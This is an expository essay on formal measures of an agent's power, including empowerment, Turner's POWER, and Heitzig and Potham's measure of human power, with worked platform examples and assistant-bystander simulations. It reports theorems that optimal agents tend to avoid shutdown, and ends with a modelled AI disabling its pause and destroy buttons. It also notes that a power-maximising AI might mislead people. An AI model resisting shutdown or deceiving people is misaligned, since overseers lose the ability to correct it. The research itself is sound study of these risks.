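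The meaning of an option count also depends on who chooses. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, surveys rankings of sets for several situations, including one where the agent picks an item from the set and another where it doesn't know which item it will get. A menu with four dishes and a lottery with four prizes both contain four items, but only the diner chooses which one to have.

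### States, actions and rules of transition

To distinguish outcomes an agent can choose from outcomes left to chance, a measure needs a model of how actions lead to outcomes. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed transition rules. Each state describes the whole situation at one moment. For every state and action, the rules give the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

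For example, a start-up needs to choose one of four cloud providers. It begins in the state "undecided" and has four actions, each of which is certain to lead to a contract with a different provider. The contracts are permanent, so the start-up then stays in the same state whatever it does.

### Empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a motive that would suit any animal or robot. They noticed that a bacterium has more options when there is sugar around it, as does a chimpanzee with social status or a person with money in the bank. Counting an agent's possible actions would not measure these options properly, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several.

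Instead, they treated an agent's actions as a message to its own sensors. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much a later sensor reading S reveals about the action A that came before it:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading before one knows the action, and H(S | A) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, and empowerment is its highest possible value across all such frequencies. A can also be a sequence of n actions, with S as the reading at the end.

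In the start-up's case, anyone who knows which contract it signed also knows which state it is in, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is highest when all four contracts are equally likely, at log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In general, k distinct and certain outcomes give log₂ k bits. A single outcome gives 0 bits because the agent's action makes no difference.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, describe the aim of empowerment as quantifying "how much an agent can reliably and perceptibly influence the world". Reliability matters because noise reduces mutual information. An agent with two buttons that always produce different results has 1 bit of empowerment. If each button instead produces the other's result one time in ten, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If the result is a coin toss regardless of the button, empowerment is zero, because two outcomes are still possible but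 the agent can't influence which one occurs.

The agent must also be able to perceive its influence. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who can see that a patient is able to make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any effect of this, the ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

The choice of n can hide differences in control. Suppose an agent goes left or right today and again tomorrow. In one world, today's choice fixes tomorrow's, while in another the agent can choose afresh. In both worlds the agent can reach two places each day, so empowerment is 1 bit for either day, even though the second world gives more control. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) raise this problem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* and suggest that looking at the whole path could solve it. The 2005 definition already allowed this, since S could be a sequence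 of readings. Measured over the whole path, the first world has two possible paths and scores 1 bit, while the second has four and scores 2.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues begin from a prominent view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. Their measure is an average over many such functions:

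POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s, γ, R) − R(s)]

The agent's present state is s. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as one now. The optimal value V(s, γ, R) is the largest total of discounted rewards that the agent could expect from s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a kind of average reward per step, since otherwise it would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1. The analyst has to choose the probability distribution from which the reward functions come.

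If the start-up signs with a provider whose state has reward r, it gets R(s) now, γr at the next step, γ²r at the one after, and so on forever, for a total of R(s) + γr/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(s) and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r. For each goal, the start-up would choose the contract with the highest reward, so its POWER is the highest of the four rewards, averaged over goals.

Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Then k rewards divide the line from 0 to 1 into k + 1 gaps with the same average length, 1/(k + 1). The highest reward is one gap below 1, so its average is k/(k + 1).

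| Permanent outcomes, each certain if chosen | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 4/5 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 8/9 |

An agent with no choice has a POWER of 1/2 because the one outcome it gets will be worth 0.5 on average. A score of 1/2 therefore doesn't mean that the agent has half of all possible control. Each doubling of the number of available outcomes adds one bit of empowerment but less and less POWER. Going from one outcome to two adds 0.17 to POWER, while going from four to eight adds 0.09.

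POWER also depends on how long the agent can stay in the states it reaches. Turner and colleagues give an example with two states. The agent can stay in the first forever but must leave the second after one step, so if it prefers the second, it can be there only every other step. Its POWER in the first state is 2/3 when only the next step matters, but falls towards 7/12 as the distant future counts for more.

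An analyst can answer the objection about similar options through the choice of distribution. If Amazon and Microsoft earn the same reward under every goal, the pair counts as one outcome, with a POWER of 1/2. But the analyst has to decide that the two are equivalent, and an unusual distribution can give strange results. For example, if the only possible goal is to reach a dead end, an agent already stuck there has the highest possible POWER.

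### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues used POWER to study optimal policies. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. To define what optimal policies "tend" to do, they reassign a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. One action tends to be optimal compared with another if it is better under at least as many of these versions as it is worse.

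"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that keeping options open tends to be optimal when the possibilities one action leads to include a copy of those another leads to. It also proves that an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time tends to move towards larger sets of possible end states.

Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out. If one of four permanent outcomes is shutdown and the rewards are independent and uniform, shutdown is the best outcome for only a quarter of goals. The paper applies the same reasoning to Pac-Man. If the rules stay the same but the scoring changes, avoiding an immediate death is still better for the player under most ways of scoring.

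Optimal agents don't always seek POWER, however. In another of the paper's examples, one route can lead to any of three final outcomes and has a POWER of 3/4. The other can lead to only two of them and has a POWER of 2/3, yet it is optimal for two thirds of goals, because the first route is a detour unless the agent wants the third outcome.

These results apply to optimal policies in environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks they observe only part of their environment. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorems also weight every reassignment of rewards equally, whereas developers try to choose good ones. The theorems don't establish when an agent that seeks POWER takes it away from others.

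*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theorems beyond optimal agents to "parametrically retargetable" procedures, which people can direct towards different results by changing their settings. Turner thinks useful ways of training AI often have this property. Researchers still have to observe a particular trained system to test whether it seeks power.

### A measure for people who make mistakes

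Optimal value can be much higher than what a person could actually achieve. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but you don't know which one. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a version of POWER that uses the policy an agent would actually find. In their example there are five final outcomes, and the agent can reach two of them only by finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. If rewards are independent and uniform, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that has learned to reach the three easy outcomes scores 3/4, and one that knows everything scores 5/6.

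Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build such limits into the measure from the start. They want an AI system, which they call a robot, to increase people's power without guessing what they want. In their measure, a goal g is a set of states that a person might wish to reach, and V(g) is the estimated chance that the person would reach it if they tried. A person's power is

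W = log₂ [V(g₁)^ζ + V(g₂)^ζ + …]

with one term for every possible goal. If a person can choose freely among k goals and be certain of reaching the chosen one, each of those terms is 1, and W is log₂ k bits, the same as empowerment.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so that unreliable options count for less. With ζ = 2, two goals that a person is certain to achieve if they try add up to 2, which gives W = 1 bit. Four goals that each have a 50% chance add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, which gives W = 0 bits. W can be negative when a person has very little control.

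V(g) accounts for limited rationality. In the model, people sometimes follow habits and otherwise favour better actions, to a degree set by a parameter β (beta), without always taking the best one. If habit plays no part and each of k actions achieves a different goal, the chance of picking the right action is e^β/(e^β + k − 1). When e^β is 10 and ζ is 2, two actions give 0.72 bits, nine give 1.47 and fifty give only 0.52, because the person often picks the wrong one. The best number of actions is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is nine in this example. For someone who never made mistakes, fifty actions would give 5.64 bits.

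W also depends on what people know about how others will act. Suppose a robot can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a fully rational person can get either task for certain, so W is 1 bit. If the robot plans to respond to the buttons in the same way but leaves them unlabelled, the person can only guess. Each goal then has a ½ chance of being achieved, so with ζ = 2, W is −1 bit. The person's empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the button determines the task whether or not they know how. W seems to better describe what someone facing two unlabelled buttons can do.

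The model uses two estimates of a person's chance of success. The first is based on what the person believes others will do, and it determines how the person acts. The second is based on the robot's own predictions of everyone's behaviour, and only this one enters W. A mistaken belief can therefore lower W by leading someone to choose an action that won't work. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may also give the robot a reason to mislead people about one another when false beliefs would help them reach more goals.

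Social norms affect people's habits and what they expect of others. If the norm is to drive on the right, each driver in the model does so and expects others to do the same. Driving on the left remains possible but would probably end in a crash. The norm therefore gives drivers more power by this measure, because they can reach more places safely than if they had to guess which side others would choose.

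Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door blocked a person's way. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, and it was rewarded only for increasing the person's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The measure can therefore produce helpful behaviour in a very simple world with one person, but they have not yet tested it on real people or in large environments.

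### What the measures take as given

All four measures need certain facts or assumptions before they can produce a score.

| Measure | Agent | Possible goals | Outcomes or states | What follows from an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting options | Whoever chooses | None | A list of options | The agent gets what it picks |
| Empowerment | Its actions and sensors | None | Sensor readings | The probability of each reading |
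| POWER | Its actions | A distribution of reward functions | A finite set of states | The probability of each next state |
| Heitzig and Potham's W | Its actions, habits, beliefs and rationality | A set of events it might want | The states in the robot's model of the world | The probability of each next state, given what everyone does |

It is easy to decide what counts as an agent when the setting is one robot in a grid, but harder in the world economy. For example, Nvidia and the US government could each stop a sale of H200 chips to China. An analyst could treat them as one agent or two, and that choice would change the power scores.

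How the analyst divides the world into states can change a score even when the world itself hasn't changed. Suppose the model of the start-up lists Amazon's data centres in Virginia and Oregon as separate outcomes. The start-up now has five options instead of four, so its empowerment rises from 2 bits to 2.32 and, if the rewards are still independent, its POWER rises from 4/5 to 5/6. If nobody cares about the difference between Virginia and Oregon, these increases are meaningless. Comparing two agents is therefore fair only if the analyst describes their options in equal detail.

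In a model of the start-up, the rules of transition would include the providers' terms of service, the price of electricity and the American export rules, as well as physics. If a new licence requirement cut the start-up off from two of the four providers, its empowerment would fall from 2 bits to 1 and its POWER from 4/5 to 2/3. A storm that destroyed those two providers' data centres would have the same effect on both measures, because none of the formulas has a term for who made the rule.

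## Can an option-counting measure register the power to set the rules?

A start-up gets the same score whether a licence rule or a storm removes its options, so the next step is to score the party that makes the rule. An invented example does this, using figures that follow from the definitions of POWER and empowerment.

A platform decides how a developer may sell an app. Under "open", the developer may use any one of four outlets, and under "closed", only outlet 1. The developer then picks an outlet permanently. The final state records only which outlet the developer uses, and only this state counts. For POWER, this means letting γ approach 1, so that rewards along the way stop mattering. Under each goal, every outlet has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

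### Scoring the platform and the developer

Under the open rule, the developer can reach four outcomes with certainty, which gives it a POWER of 4/5, or 0.8, and an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Under the closed rule, it can reach only one, so its POWER is 0.5 and its empowerment is 0 bits.

The platform doesn't know which outlet the developer prefers, so under the open rule it treats all four as equally likely choices. The platform's own rewards for the outlets are r₁ to r₄. It gets r₁ if it closes and expects m, the average of the four rewards, if it opens. It picks the larger, so its POWER is the average of max(r₁, m) over all goals.

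- max(r₁, m) is m plus the amount, if any, by which r₁ exceeds m. The average of m is 1/2.
- r₁ − m is ¾ × (r₁ − a), where a is the average of r₂, r₃ and r₄.
- For a given a, the amount by which r₁ exceeds it is (1 − a)²/2 on average, counting any shortfall as zero.
- The average of (1 − a)² is the square of its mean plus its variance, or 1/4 + 1/36 = 5/18. Half of that is 5/36.

POWER = 1/2 + ¾ × 5/36 = 29/48, or about 0.60

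To calculate empowerment, let p be the probability that the platform chooses open. The developer then ends up at outlet 1 with probability 1 − ¾p and at each of the others with probability p/4. Knowing the rule leaves 2 bits of uncertainty if it is open and none if it is closed, so the average remaining uncertainty is 2p. Empowerment is the maximum of H(S) − 2p, which occurs when p is about 0.43 and equals 1.414 − 0.856, or about 0.56 bits.

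If the platform can instead choose the one outlet the developer must use, it can bring about any of four outcomes with certainty. Its POWER rises to 0.8 and its empowerment to 2 bits.

| What the platform can do | Platform's POWER | Platform's empowerment | Developer's POWER | Developer's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the rule is open | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.8 | 2 bits |
| Nothing, and the rule is closed | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0 bits |
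| Choose open or closed | 0.60 | 0.56 bits | 0.8 or 0.5 | 2 or 0 bits |
| Name the one permitted outlet | 0.8 | 2 bits | 0.5 | 0 bits |

### Where the platform's power appears

In the first two rows, the rule is a fixed part of the environment, and the platform has the same scores as a bystander with no influence. When the model treats rule-setting as an action, part of the platform's power appears in its scores. Option-counting measures can therefore register at least some deliberate rule-setting. Guzzini's argument that Krasner's meta-power fits a theory of choosing agents would predict this, since a Markov decision process models a choosing agent.

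The size of the platform's score is harder to accept. The platform scores 0.60 when it can choose between open and closed, while the developer scores 0.8 under the open rule, which the platform could have withheld. The platform's score is from before the rule is known and the developer's is from after, but the developer also scores higher before the announcement, with a POWER of 0.65 if it thinks the two rules are equally likely.

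Turner and colleagues prove that no agent's POWER can exceed the average of the highest reward among all states. In this example that ceiling is 0.8, and the developer under the open rule already reaches it, although it has its options only because the platform allowed them. The measure gives its top scores to agents that can choose the exact final outcome, and a platform that opens four outlets leaves that choice to the developer. Yet Strange thought structural power typically worked this way, by changing the range of choices without pushing anyone towards one of them. The platform that dictates the outlet scores highest, but its power is closer to relational power.

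The platform's score also depends on what it expects the developer to do. If the developer would always pick outlet 3 when free to choose, the platform can guarantee either of two outcomes, and it scores 0.67 and 1 bit. If the developer would always pick outlet 1, the rule doesn't affect the final state, and the platform scores 0.5 and 0 bits, though closing would still remove three of the developer's options. If the final state recorded the rule as well as the outlet, the platform's empowerment would rise from 0.56 bits to 1 bit, even though what it can do to others would not change.

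The score also grows little with the number of people who must follow the rule. With five developers choosing independently, and a final state that records every developer's outlet, the platform's empowerment is 0.99 bits. It can never exceed 1 bit, because the platform has only two rules to choose from. Its POWER stays below 0.625 however many developers there are. Yet each developer loses 2 bits when the outlets are closed, so a thousand developers lose 2,000 bits in total. This is a serious fault for studying the world economy, where most rules are important because of how many people must follow them.

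Finally, before a measure can score rule-setting, the analyst has to use other means to identify who chooses between open and closed. In the case of Hugging Face, that could be the site's managers, Nvidia or the competition authorities.

### Unintended effects

Guzzini's second meaning of structural power covers effects that a strong party never intended. If the platform closes three outlets as a by-product of a new security policy, without considering developers, its POWER is still 0.60, because the formula averages over many goals and does not depend on which one the platform has. In this respect the measure does better than the theories of choosing agents that Guzzini criticised, in which power has to begin with an intention.

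Empowerment counts only effects that the agent can perceive, so the result is different if the platform doesn't track which outlets developers use. The developer's empowerment still falls from 2 bits to 0.

POWER comes close to the broad definition that Guzzini takes from Morriss, because it is calculated as if every agent followed the best policy available, whether or not the agent could find it. This makes it useful to someone who wants to know what a central bank could do to them, but less useful for assigning blame.

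This assumes that the model includes the people affected. If the states in a model of American monetary policy recorded only American prices and jobs, the model would show the Federal Reserve as having no power over Mexico. The analyst's omission would have the same result as the central bank's own inattention to Mexico.

### A rule that nobody made

Guzzini's third meaning can be illustrated with the same example without the platform. The developer may use any of the four outlets, but nearly all customers shop at outlet 1 because nearly all sellers are there. The developer's POWER is still 0.8 and its empowerment 2 bits, as under the open rule, because nobody bars it from the other outlets and the average over goals gives reaching an empty shop the same weight as reaching a busy one. An analyst can correct this by giving more weight to goals that involve having customers, but the measure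 then reflects the constraint only because the analyst already knows the market.

The owner of outlet 1 benefits from the habit, but its empowerment over the market is zero if it has no way to change where people shop. Option-counting measures therefore avoid the benefit fallacy, which is to infer power from good fortune. The dollar's stability would raise Panama's score only if that stability gave Panama more options. Profits can raise the owner's score in the same way, if the model runs long enough for the owner to spend them.

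The measures have nothing corresponding to Guzzini's "governance", the effects of shared practices rather than of particular agents. In a footnote to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggest scoring a group by the goals its members could reach together, which might serve as a substitute. No single seller can move the market from outlet 1. If all the sellers together could move it to any of the four outlets, their collective power over its location would be 2 bits, compared with zero for each alone. The gap would show how far the arrangement depends on a failure to coordinate. Heitzig and Potham don't develop the idea, and somebody would still have to decide which groups could realistically act together.

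### Control over wants and habits

A platform could leave all four outlets open but persuade the developer to want only outlet 1. Guzzini connects this kind of power with Lukes, who argued that power may be greatest when a conflict of interests never surfaces.

If the analyst keeps the original spread of goals, the developer's POWER remains 0.8, so the persuasion has no effect on the score. The analyst could instead use the developer's new goals. If the developer now values outlet 1 at 1 and everything else at 0, its POWER is 1 under either rule. Closing the other three outlets then doesn't lower its score, and the persuaded developer scores higher than one with varied goals and a free choice. Neither result is satisfactory, because the first ignores the manipulation and the second counts it as a gain for the developer.

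Habit is easier to handle, because Heitzig and Potham build it into W, their 2025 measure. Suppose the developer turns to outlet 1 out of habit nine times in ten, whatever its goal, and otherwise picks the outlet it wants. It is then certain to reach outlet 1 when that is its goal, but has only a one-in-ten chance of reaching any other outlet it wants. With ζ = 2, W is log₂(1 + 3 × 0.1²), or 0.04 bits, compared with 2 bits for a developer without the habit. A practice that nobody thinks to question could therefore lower W even though every outlet remains open.

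The analyst has to put the habit into the model first. Heitzig and Potham say that people's habits and their expectations of one another are the only parts of the model that depend heavily on meaning rather than on the structure of states and actions. Attention and shared stories might also belong in the model. Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* that control over others begins with their attention, which shared stories direct towards some possible futures and away from others.

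The list of goals can also go wrong. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham warn that a list may split some goals into many more variants than others, and that somebody could exploit this. They suggest treating every state of the world as a possible goal, which removes the need for a separate list but moves the problem to the list of states. An analyst who takes the outlets from the platform's own catalogue may leave out the developer's option of selling directly to customers. In Guzzini's account, Ashley's version of impersonal power includes this case, where people never define an issue and so never have to exclude it from the agenda.

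### Options that someone can take back

A harder case arises when the platform helps the developer instead of closing its outlets. The developer begins with outlet 1 alone and a POWER of 0.5. The platform then gives it access to three more outlets, and the developer's POWER rises to 0.8. The platform's own POWER rises from 0.5 to 0.60, because it can now choose whether to keep those outlets open. Under Turner and colleagues' definition, the developer "seeks power" by accepting the offer. But the platform can now threaten to withdraw that access.

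Allowing for the chance of withdrawal doesn't solve this. If the platform closes the outlets with probability w before the developer can use them, the developer's POWER is 0.8 − 0.3w, which is never less than the 0.5 it started with. Worse, the platform never has to carry out a threat that always works, so w is zero and the developer scores highest when it is most obedient.

The threat appears only if the model includes what the platform wants in return. In this version, the developer also chooses whether to criticise the platform in public, and the final state records that choice. With outlet 1 alone, the developer has two possible outcomes, critical or silent, and a POWER of 2/3 (0.67). With unconditional access to four outlets, it has eight outcomes and a POWER of 8/9 (0.89). If the platform closes three outlets to critics, five outcomes remain (four for a silent developer and one for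 a critical one), and POWER is 5/6 (0.83). The developer is then better off than it was without the platform, but worse off than it would be with unconditional access.

Dependence can also grow after the favour. Suppose a developer already runs two of the four outlets itself, which gives it a POWER of 0.67. The platform offers it access to all four, raising its POWER to 0.8, and takes over running one of the developer's two outlets, which the developer then lets lapse. Before the lapse, the platform's withdrawal would have reduced the developer's POWER to 0.67, a loss of 0.13. Afterwards, withdrawal would reduce it to 0.5, a loss of 0.3. The developer's POWER with the platform's help is 0.8 in both cases, but the platform can ask for much more after the lapse.

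A second score, for what the developer could do without the platform, would show this. The fallback is hard to estimate, particularly if nobody has had to use it for years.

### Comparing rule-takers

A natural fix is to measure how much the platform's rules change the developer's score, instead of scoring the platform itself. Between open and closed rules, the developer's score differs by 0.3 in POWER or 2 bits of empowerment. Summed across developers, this difference grows with each additional developer, unlike the platform's own score.

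This fails when the platform names the one permitted outlet. The developer's POWER is then 0.5 whichever outlet the platform names, so the difference between the rules is zero, even though the platform alone decides which outlet the developer can use. POWER averages over all goals, so it does not reflect how much a developer who wants outlet 2 cares which outlet the platform picks.

The analyst can avoid this by comparing the rules for each goal separately and averaging only at the end. The best of four rewards is 4/5 on average and the worst is 1/5, so the average gap between the best and worst rule is 0.6. For the platform that chooses between open and closed, the same calculation gives 0.3, because opening never makes the developer worse off. The platform with more control over the developer now scores higher.

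This revised comparison seems the most useful of the simple repairs. But an analyst can use it to attribute the difference to someone only after establishing who can switch between the rules, and it doesn't show which alternative rules are realistic. For the dollar, the analyst would have to guess what the world would look like under an untried currency system.

### When help for one person costs another

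*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests a comparison of this kind by simulation. A user, a bystander and an AI assistant share a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each pursue their own changing goals, and the assistant is trained only to help the user. The assistant counts as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's empowerment is lower than it would have been had the assistant acted at random.

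The experiment used 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. Some assistants were trained to raise the user's empowerment, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
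| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, with no body of its own on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of assistant didn't differ significantly in the first two rows, but they did in the last two. Both worked in the same layouts, so the layouts alone can't explain the losses. Yang and colleagues offer a plausible hypothesis. The goal-inferring assistant may have frozen the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise, whereas the other assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to interfere.

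Some assistants affected the bystander indirectly, by changing its surroundings. In one layout, an assistant that could push and pull boxes arranged them to form a narrow gap and then stood in it, creating a small chokepoint. The assistant's objective contained nothing about the bystander, so this is quite close to the unintended effects that interested Strange, and the comparison still registers it.

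In another layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because moving the box would not have helped the user. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident. The loss would presumably have disappeared if Yang and colleagues had compared the assistant with one that did nothing. The platform example has the same problem. Compared with a platform that picks its rule by tossing a coin, the developer loses 1 bit on average if the platform closes and gains 1 bit if it opens. The loss from closing is 2 bits compared with a platform that is always open, and zero compared with one that is always closed. The choice of reference determines whether a closed platform has taken something away or merely not given it, and people who argue about platforms disagree about this.

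The measure would also give the same result for people who have given up trying and people who never had a choice. Yang and colleagues use "effective" empowerment, which depends on what the bystander actually does rather than on the best it could do. By that definition, a developer that always uses outlet 2 has no empowerment even under the open rule.

In a further test on 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for both the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of these layouts, an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, while the user reached fewer goals. The researchers weighted the two people equally but see no correct way to set the weights. The method also requires the assistant to know what each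 bystander could do, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

The results show that the comparison works when everything about the environment is known. The simulated bystanders never adapted to the assistant, but rule-takers in the world economy do adapt, as Russia and China did by building payment systems. The measure also covered only the next three steps at a time, while the effects of a rule such as TRIPS take decades to appear.

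### Adding up everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham go further and combine the power of everyone affected into a single number, which they want an AI system to increase. In the 2026 paper, the total for people with individual powers W₁, W₂ and so on is

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξW₁) + 2^(−ξW₂) + …)

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the total favours people with little power. Their 2025 paper sets it to 1 and ranks the following cases the same way. If two developers can each use two outlets, each has 1 bit and P is 0. If one has only one outlet, P stays below 0 however many the other has. No gain for a favoured developer can therefore make up for reducing another from two outlets to one.

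A rule that harms many people or leaves a few with nothing will therefore lower P. This corrects a flaw in the platform's own score, which tends to ignore how many people the rule affects. But P doesn't record who made the rule, and it gives very powerful people almost no weight. If the platform's owner counts as one of the people and her power rises from 10 bits to 20, the sum in brackets changes by less than 0.001. Heitzig and Potham chose this because their main worry is people who lose power. So a great concentration of power appears in P only when it leaves somebody else with less. They also say they did not study people's ability to influence other people's power, which is what a rule-setter has.

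They expect an AI system that increases human power to gain power too, perhaps more than people do, for instance if it makes discoveries that only it can understand. They leave open whether this would be a problem as long as people's power also increased. The example of the developer with four borrowed outlets is a reason to think it would be.

### Promises and worst cases

A binding promise could protect the developer from withdrawal, so it matters whether the measure takes such promises into account, and the 2025 and 2026 versions differ on this. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham assumed that people expect the AI to take the action worst for their goal, among those it has not promised to avoid. They made this assumption to give the AI a reason to make commitments, "not for realism". It affects only how people act in the model, because W still uses what the AI actually plans to do.

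For example, suppose the developer must build its app for a particular outlet before the platform announces a rule, and the platform secretly intends to choose the open rule. A developer who wants outlet 2, 3 or 4 expects a closed rule and thinks it will fail whatever it does, so it builds for an outlet at random and has a one-in-four chance of success. A developer who wants outlet 1 is certain to succeed. With ζ = 2 and no other mistakes, W is log₂(1 + 3 × ¼²), or 0.25 bits. If the platform commits itself to the open rule in advance, W rises to 2 bits.

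The 2026 version drops the worst-case assumption. Heitzig and Potham now prove that an AI helping one fully rational person should commit to what it would have done anyway, if the person thinks any action the AI hasn't ruled out might happen. Such a commitment never lowers the person's power and usually raises it. In the outlet example, however, it makes no difference, because a rational developer who thinks the open rule is even slightly possible builds for the outlet it wants. The platform does choose open, so the developer's W is a perfect 2 bits, even though the platform has promised nothing and keeps its right to close.

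The newer assumption is more realistic about people, but it makes the measure less sensitive to power that somebody holds in reserve. Reporting a worst-case score beside the expected one would show how much of the developer's power depends on the platform's goodwill. The developer's worst-case score would be 0 bits until the platform gave up its right to close. That score would be too strict on its own, because almost everyone's options depend on someone who could in theory destroy them.

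The 2026 paper also mentions a constraint under which an AI may take only actions that it doesn't expect to reduce people's long-term total power below the present level. A platform under this constraint could open its outlets but normally couldn't close them again. The constraint would suit an AI system whose designers could build it in. A company under the same constraint might never open the outlets.

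Another of their proposals addresses dependence by having the AI assume that it might stop working, or even turn against people, at some small rate. With a 10% chance of failure, W for the developer that has two outlets of its own is log₂(2 + 2 × 0.9²), or 1.86 bits, if it keeps both in working order, and 1.78 bits if it lets one lapse. The adjustment favours the safer arrangement, but by so little that a modest saving from closing the spare outlet could outweigh it.

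Without some such adjustment, an AI that maximises human power has a reason to make itself hard to remove. Heitzig and Potham model a system with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. In one simulation, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. The system disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to use it, because destroying the system would end its help permanently. It leaves the pause button working only if the chance of the person pressing it at any step is below about one in eleven. The system would disable the pause button in more cases if its help were worth more. By their approximation, the threshold would fall to about one in twenty if the help were worth 20 bits instead of 10.
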